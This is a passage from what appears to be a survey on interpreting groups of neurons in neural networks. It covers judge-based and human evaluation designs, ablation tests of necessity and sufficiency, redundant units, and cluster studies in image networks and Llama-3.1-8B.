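The result for random directions matters most for groups, because the average of a group's activations is itself a direction. If random directions produce a clear theme as often as single units do, a clear theme among a group's top ten inputs is weak evidence that the clustering found anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. They also found some directions that tracked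 the same words in all four collections, so the illusion doesn't affect every direction. They recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. This takes little extra work and would improve most of the studies of groups described so far.

### Language models as judges

In one common design, a language model judge reads ten excerpts that activate feature A and ten that activate feature B, then decides which of the two features a new excerpt activates. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 of these trials for each setting when they compared units with transcoder features. The same design would work equally well for groups of units, and it could also test the labels that a language model wrote for Shilov and colleagues' groups.

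In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski adapted the design to test clusters of the contexts in which a single unit fires (rows of the activation matrix), rather than groups of units. They wanted to see whether clustering could separate a polysemantic unit's meanings. For example, one unit in Gemma 3 4B fires on "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", among other words, and the method should put these in different clusters.

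They chose 50 units at random from one layer and collected up to 4,096 contexts that strongly activated each one. Their simplest method used k-means to sort a unit's contexts into 16 clusters according to the activations of the other units. The alternatives assigned each context to whichever related transcoder feature was most active. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then took two tests:

- It saw ten contexts from each of two clusters and decided which cluster a new context came from. There were 60 trials per unit.
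- It saw contexts that activate the four other units closest to each cluster, and again had to place a context from one of the clusters. There were far fewer trials, about 1,500 across all the methods.

| How the contexts were clustered | Using contexts from the clusters | Using four related units |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary transcoder | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Transcoder trained to match small sets of units | 92.7% | 65.7% |
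| Transcoder whose features started as copies of units | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| Transcoder with every feature tied to one unit | 91.8% | 59.8% |

All five methods produced clusters that the judge could easily tell apart. The test with related units is more relevant here because it measures whether four units together reveal what a fifth responds to. The two simplest methods, k-means and the ordinary transcoder, did best on this test. This surprised the researchers, who had designed some of the other methods to match features with small sets of units. The standard errors are about three percentage points, so the top two are too close to rank, but both clearly beat the last two methods.

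An accuracy of 76% suggests that a small group can often clarify a polysemantic unit. It doesn't show that four units are better than one, because the judge never saw contexts from the closest unit alone. Four random units would also have been a useful control.

More generally, automated scores can fail to distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged whether marked words in new texts fitted the descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every appearance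 of a word received a new random code.

This seems to happen because a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that fires only on the word "table" is easy to describe, even if it comes from a random network. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each feature. Features from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few words, while in later layers, features from the trained models responded to a wider range.

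They conclude that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra. The gap between trained and random models was also larger in small models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found that the scores did separate the two. One could defend the scores as correct, because single-word features are easy to understand, but this defence supports only the claim that people can understand a feature, not the claim that the feature reveals something the network learned.

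Later work suggests the problem is more serious. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept part of the autoencoder at or close to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test with 3,200 known features planted in the data at varying frequencies, three of four popular types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

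*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to retrain the autoencoder from another seed and check whether the same features reappear. Features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could again score highly, but they didn't reappear, so retraining can reveal a failure that the description score misses. Nobody seems to have run these checks on groups of units, but grouping wouldn't prevent the same problem.

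### An experiment with people

Human studies of groups of units appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent experiments with people tend to use single units or learned features, as Colin and colleagues did. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment that started with 21 participants and tested two autoencoder features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. Participants named each concept from five images and then estimated the feature's responses. They took 25 minutes on average for the two features, which helps explain why researchers prefer language models to human participants.

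A larger study would be more practical with a simpler question, such as the two-picture choice that Klindt and colleagues used to check their index. Participants would see example pictures that excite a unit or group, then choose which of two new pictures also excites it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researcher would measure a group's response as the average of its members' standardised activations, and would fix that rule in advance. The study would need at least four conditions: real groups, one randomly chosen member of each, random groups from the same layer, and groups from an untrained network.

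The number of groups matters as much as the number of people. Suppose participants are right 75% of the time for single units and 80% for groups, and the true advantage varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 107 groups, with 30 answers per group in each condition. Even with unlimited answers, it would need about 71 groups because the advantage varies between them. A study with 110 groups and four conditions would need 13,200 answers, or 40 from each of 330 people. The evaluation in *NeuroCartography* used about 43 sets from its clustering method.

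Neither the participants nor the people preparing the questions should know which condition a question belongs to. A fixed rule should select the pictures, for example by taking the right answer from the top 1% of responses and the wrong one from the middle of the range. No participant should see both a group and one of its members, since seeing one would help them answer questions about the other. Where possible, both new pictures should show the same kind of object. Otherwise a participant who has worked out only that a group responds to dogs would score as well as one who has noticed that it responds to floppy ears.

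Some questions should pair the two new pictures with examples from an unrelated unit. Accuracy on these should be close to 50%. If it is 60%, people can recognise the right answers for some other reason, such as more striking photographs, and 60% should be the baseline for the other questions. Half of the remaining questions should use pictures from a different collection, to detect descriptions that work only on the photographs used to form the groups.

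## Testing whether the network relies on the groups

A network may barely use a group of units that people understand well, as in the invented lawn example at the start. Testing whether the network relies on a group requires ablation.

### Removing a group and keeping only the group

The two tests that Golechha and colleagues used on separately trained groups work for any group. A group is necessary for a task if the network fails without it, and sufficient if the network still succeeds with only that group switched on.

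A group can pass the test for necessity and fail the test for sufficiency, or vice versa. Suppose a network recognises terriers with one group of units for fur and another for ears. Each group is necessary but not sufficient if the network needs both, and sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough.

Both tests also come in graded forms. In their study of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues combined the faithfulness score, which measures sufficiency, with a score for necessity:

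completeness = (preference with the chosen units ablated − preference with all units ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with all units ablated)

The best completeness score is 0, which means that none of the model's preference for the right verb remains without the chosen units. The set of about 200 units scored close to 0.

The simplest kind of ablation sets activations to zero, but the choice of replacement can affect the result. Suppose a unit outputs about 5 on every input. It carries almost no information about the input, but later layers may have adjusted to that constant 5, so setting it to zero could ruin the network's output. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, which removes only the variation. A third option is to replace it with the unit's activation on a different input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation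 for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls zero ablation unprincipled unless a unit's default value is zero. Replacing activations with their average can also produce unnatural values. If the joint activations of two units always lie on a circle, their average can be the centre, a combination the units never produce.

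The choice of replacement activations can decide the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits seemed to have a small advantage on the range of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement activations came from other inputs, but it was not significant with mean ablation and disappeared with zero ablation.

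### Why a necessary group may have no necessary member

Suppose two units each output 1 when a picture shows a dog, and a later unit adds their outputs but can't go above 1. Removing just one of the two leaves the later unit at 1, while removing both takes it to 0, so the pair is necessary even though neither unit is necessary on its own.

Mueller compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw was necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle if the first had missed. Researchers had found backups of this kind in language models by 2024, but Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of several parts usually add up, so removing one of them still makes a measurable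 difference.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of backups in GPT-2 Small. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary. Removing three attention heads that help it do so changed its preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

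They also proved that measurements of individual parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose importance has grown. This ranked the eight known backups far above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score calculated from the intact network. The method requires already knowing the main heads.

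Clustering can also help here, because it tends to put near-copies in the same group, so one ablation removes them all. But this complicates comparisons with random groups, because removing a random group usually leaves a near-copy of each removed unit in place. Removing a clustered group may therefore do more damage than removing a random one, even if the clustered group has no special function.

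### What to compare the damage with

Removing almost any large set of units does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured necessity against a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

For example, if accuracy is originally 80%, falls to 72% without the random set and falls to 40% without the circuit, necessity is 0.4.

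The study covered six tasks in five language models. A task's circuit contained the parts that ranked among the most influential 10% on at least half of the task's examples. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit sometimes did little more damage than removing another task's circuit. With one of the two gradient-based scores, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Those circuits were necessary, but largely because the model needs the same parts for all the tasks.

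Circuits made of single units were much more specific to their tasks. However, they included only about 4% of the units influential on a typical example, so most of the influential units varied from one example to the next. The two scores also selected rather different units for the same task (average Jaccard similarity 0.16).

In a larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found strong specificity across whole domains. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of units with the largest estimated effect, replaced those units' activations, and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

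Ablating a domain's units reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language units, where ablation reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%. Zero ablation, mean ablation and substituting activations from altered versions of the same problem all gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

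This is good evidence that models rely on different units for different kinds of task. But Han and colleagues chose the units using labelled tasks. They clustered the tasks by how many units they shared, which recovered the four domains well, but they did not cluster the units. The study therefore does not show whether an unsupervised method would find groups that the models rely on.

### Comparing clustered groups with random ones

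Hod and colleagues used normalised spectral clustering to group units in image networks without supervision, then tested the groups. They measured similarity between units either by the absolute weights connecting them, as Filan and colleagues did, or by the squared Spearman correlations between their activations. They clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, which gave four sets of groups per network. When a group spanned several layers, they treated its units in each layer as a separate group.

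They removed each group, measured the drop in accuracy, and did the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clustered group's rank among the 20 became a percentile between 0.025, if it did more damage than all the random groups, and 0.975, if it did less than all of them. They then combined the percentiles:

Fisher statistic = average over groups of −log(percentile)

The Fisher statistic's chance value is 0.98. Its logarithm gives most weight to the groups that do best. A group that beats all 19 random groups contributes 3.69, and one that loses to all 19 contributes 0.03. If half the groups beat all 19 and the other half lost to all 19, the statistic would be 1.86, almost twice the chance value, although the groups' average rank would be no better than chance.

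Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure. If x is the damage from removing a group and m is the average damage from its random counterparts, then

effect measure = average over groups of 2x / (x + m)

An effect measure of 1 means that a group does as much damage as the average random group, and 1.05 means about 10% more. This measure has the opposite bias. If half the groups did twice the damage of random groups and half did none, their average damage would match that of random groups, but the effect measure would be 0.67. A value below 1 is therefore weak evidence that clustered groups do less damage on average.

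The researchers also measured coherence, meaning whether a group's units respond to something in common. To measure coherence with input features, they used optimisation to construct an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible, then recorded the strength of the response. The table gives results for groups formed one layer at a time.

| Network | Groups formed from | Damage: Fisher statistic | Damage: effect measure | Coherence: Fisher statistic | Coherence: effect measure |
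|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Weights | 2.05 | 1.061 | 1.21 | 1.024 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Activations | 1.69 | 0.929 | 1.36 | 1.026 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.15 | 0.808 | 1.00 | 1.013 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.56 | 0.956 | 2.67 | 1.379 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.15 | 1.168 | 1.90 | 1.076 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activations | 1.66 | 1.063 | 1.85 | 1.056 |

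Across all networks tested by ablation, the Fisher statistic for damage was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven. Clustering therefore finds unusually important groups more often than chance would, but a typical group may be no more important than a random one, so the network may not need any given group.

The researchers found little sign that groups specialised in particular classes. They checked whether removing a group hurt some classes much more than others, and whether the network confidently assigned the group's constructed image to one class. At most six of the 40 Fisher statistics for these two measures were significantly above chance. A group could still contribute to a useful intermediate feature, such as a texture that many classes share, but the study was not designed to identify what a group does.

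### Whether the coherence score restates the correlations

Activation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network had the strongest coherence result, with a Fisher statistic of 2.67 and an effect measure of 1.379. A group with that effect measure responds about 2.2 times as strongly to its constructed image as random groups do to theirs.

This is partly to be expected, given how the groups were formed. If units tend to respond strongly to the same photographs, it should be easier to construct one image that excites them all. The clustering and the coherence score also both use the absolute values of activations before the ReLU. Because the constructed image is new, the score doesn't merely repeat the correlations, but it isn't an independent test of whether the groups are meaningful.

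Grouping units by their weights avoids the direct overlap between clustering and scoring, because the clustering doesn't use any activations. In the CIFAR-10 network, the layer-by-layer weight groups had a Fisher statistic of 1.00 and an effect measure of 1.013, so most of the strong result from activation groups disappears. In the ImageNet networks, however, weight groups were about as coherent as activation groups, and the overlap can't explain the weight groups' coherence. In VGG-19, weight groups had a Fisher statistic of 2.23 and an effect measure of 1.099, compared with 2.01 and 1.081 for activation groups.

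Weight-based groups can still contain near-copies, since units with similar incoming weights will respond alike. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that this redundancy would make a group coherent, and perhaps important, for an uninteresting reason. They argue that it is not the whole explanation, because clustering by activations should detect redundancy more easily than clustering by weights. Yet the activation-based groups were not reliably more important or coherent than the weight-based ones.

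They also argue that networks trained without dropout or weight decay, which should contain less redundancy, did as well or better on many measures. But the paper gives exactly the same figures for these networks in the ablation tests and in the tests with constructed images. At least one set is probably a copying mistake, so this comparison can't settle the question.

### Finding groups in Llama-3.1-8B

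Shilov and colleagues chose units by their estimated effect on the prediction, instead of by how strongly they respond, and tested the resulting groups on new text. Their procedure had four steps:

1. For each of about ten million prompts, they found the word or word fragment that Llama-3.1-8B considered most likely to come next. They scored every unit by its influence on that prediction at the prompt's last token.
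2. They kept the five most influential units in each of the first 30 of the model's 32 layers and linked units that often appeared together, using the z-score described earlier.
3. They ran Leiden at six resolutions and pooled the groups. They removed 17 "always on" units, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded groups with more than 128 units.
4. They tested the remaining groups by ablation on about ten million other prompts.

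The influence score is

influence = | activation × slope |

where the slope is how fast the log probability of the top prediction changes as the unit's activation changes. An activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 give an influence of 0.6. This estimates how much the log probability would change if the unit's activation were zero, assuming that the slope stays constant. One calculation through the model and one back through it give the scores for all units, which is what makes ten million prompts feasible.

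To check the score, the researchers applied it to arithmetic prompts, for which earlier work had identified important units in one layer. The 40 highest-scoring units in that layer included 61% to 93% of the previously identified ones, depending on the type of question.

The final step measures changes in the prediction with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. An ablation that changes these to 70% and 30% gives a KL divergence of 0.12, and one that changes them to 30% and 70% gives 0.79.

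A group had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same set of layers:

- Group necessity: removing the group gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: removing all units in those layers except the "always on" ones also gives at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: keeping only the group and the "always on" units in those layers gives at most 0.2.

The sufficiency test could be meaningless without the layer necessity test. If the units in a layer hardly affect a prediction, keeping any one group and removing the rest would hardly change the prediction.

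Sufficiency here has a narrow meaning, because the other layers, the attention heads and the activations at earlier words all continue to work normally. The researchers also tried different subsets of each group's layers, so a group had several chances to pass. All the ablations replaced activations with zero. This choice can matter a lot, so it would be worthwhile to repeat the tests with mean ablation. Keeping the "always on" units probably reduces the problem, because zero is an especially unnatural value for them.

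### The group for words after "an"

The six-unit group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". The researchers had selected these prompts because the group passed on them, so they alone would not show how reliably the group promotes such words after "an". The researchers therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the group.

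Removing the six units gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept the six units and four "always on" units but removed the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers, the median was 0.053. The original top word had an average probability of 0.57. This probability changed by an average of 0.42 when they removed the group and 0.08 when they kept it.

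Removing every unit in those layers except the "always on" ones did less damage than removing the six alone, giving a median of 3.15. This may be because some of the other units make words that would be wrong after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

The researchers then looked at how the six units contribute, individually and in combination. On 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, they tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing its members. They always kept the "always on" units and removed the other units in the six layers.

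| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

No single member of the group is necessary. The pair in layers 5 and 12 can replace even the unit in layer 14, which produces most of the group's effect when kept alone. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

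This resembles overdetermination, which Mueller had not seen confirmed in a language model. But the six units are in different layers, so a later unit could be a backup that responds when an earlier one is removed. Measuring the remaining units' activations after each removal would help distinguish these explanations.

Other groups are much less redundant. One group of seven units helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single unit from it raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Even when a group is necessary, researchers can therefore tell little about its individual units until they test them.

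### How much of the model's behaviour the groups account for

The 10.3% of new prompts mentioned earlier are those on which a group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Passing in one layer falls far short of explaining the whole prediction. Requiring one group to account for at least four layers reduced the figure to 8.7%, and requiring twelve reduced it to 3.3%. Small groups accounted for much of the 10.3%, since groups of at most 16 units covered 6.7% of prompts for at least one layer.

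Many of the groups have simple functions. A language model read examples for each group and classified 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and another 19.5% as making particular words less likely. It classified only 2.9% as handling grammar, but these accounted for 15.3% of the prompts covered by the classified groups. Shilov and colleagues treat these labels only as illustrations, and the ablation results don't depend on them.

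Some groups do more than complete phrases. The researchers found that one group of 42 units supports multiplication in explicit arithmetic problems, prime factorisation and conversions from kilometres to miles. Reuse across different kinds of text is better evidence of a general function than many successes on one template.

Small groups could explain more than the 10.3% figure, partly because the method looks only at the last token. In "2+5=", some units may read the two numbers at earlier positions and others may add them at the end, but the method can't connect the two sets. Leiden also assigns each unit to only one group at each resolution, which is another reason the figure could be too low.

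The influence scores come from the intact model, so the search can also miss dormant backups of the kind that Gong and colleagues studied. The necessity test can still reveal that a backup is missing from the group. If the backup takes over when the group is removed, the prediction may barely change, in which case the group fails the test.

### Activation scores compared with gradient scores

Shilov and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the search, using about one million prompts, to compare ways of choosing the five units per layer. They used the same three ablation tests and thresholds for every method. The table shows the share of 852,263 prompts that the best 10,000 groups accounted for.

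| How the units were scored | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × slope for the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × slope | 9.04% |
| Activation × slope for the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × slope for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Slope alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the unit's output weights | 2.74% |
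| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The researchers made the shuffled groups by taking groups from the best method and swapping units between them within each layer. This kept each group's size and layers but broke up its original combination of units. The drop from 9.94% to 2.91% is strong evidence that the combinations matter.

In the bottom three rows, the groups found from activations alone did no better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that activations alone are not enough to find causally important groups. This fits Lange and colleagues' result that units with similar responses need not have similar effects, and this test used actual ablations in a much larger model. However, activations were useful in combination with the slope. Multiplying the slope by the activation raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%.

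The result doesn't show that activation-based groups are no better than chance, because the shuffled groups came from gradient-based groups that had already accounted for at least one prompt. They therefore contained units that the researchers knew could be influential. Shuffling the activation-based groups themselves would give a proper chance level for those groups, and it might be well below 2.91%.

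The test also somewhat favours gradient scores. Activation multiplied by slope estimates how the top prediction would change if a unit's activation were set to zero, and the necessity test sets activations to zero and measures the change. The method therefore selects units using an approximation of the test later used to evaluate them. This isn't circular, because the final tests use new prompts and actually ablate whole groups, and a group must also pass the sufficiency test. Choosing units by their effect is reasonable when the claim is that a network relies on a group.

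But the test is less suitable for measuring every effect an activation-based group might have. A unit that responds to the topic of a sentence may have little effect on the next word but still affect a word several positions later, when an attention head passes on its information. Ablating the unit at the last token and measuring only the change in the next word would miss this later effect.

The comparison also tested only one kind of activation-based grouping. It recorded which five of the 14,336 units in each layer had the highest activation scores on each prompt. Most of the methods described earlier use the complete activation matrix, including moderate and low activations. Clustering by Pearson correlation, for example, could find different groups, and nobody seems to have run the same three tests on such groups.

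A small experiment in Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* suggests that the choice of what to record matters a great deal. It grouped pieces of the weights in 20 small networks whose mechanisms were already known. Grouping pieces by whether they were causally important on the same inputs recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly (adjusted Rand index 0.99), while grouping them by whether they pushed the output in similar directions did no better than chance.

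The write-up is informal, and the result reversed on a separate set of artificial test cases, where similar output directions scored 0.36 and shared importance about zero. Still, the main result agrees with that of Shilov and colleagues, who also linked units that were influential on the same prompts. The experiment does not support grouping by raw activations, because "coactivation" in its title refers to learned causal importance.

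Activation-based grouping has better support when it is applied to learned directions. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of one prompt, ignoring features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text.

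Some of these groups affected the model's answers. When the researchers switched off a group for China and strengthened one for Nigeria, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Swapping countries this way worked 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they used only the most influential feature for each country. Switching off groups for country facts had little effect on two unrelated language tasks.

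The method worked less well for verbs. Changing the verb succeeded 48% of the time, and changing what the model should do with it, such as giving the past tense, succeeded 23% of the time. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect, and Deng and colleagues chose groups partly by hand after seeing what removing them did. They compared whole groups with single features but not with random groups of the same size. The study shows that grouping by activations can find sets of features that control an answer, but not how often the groups it finds do so.
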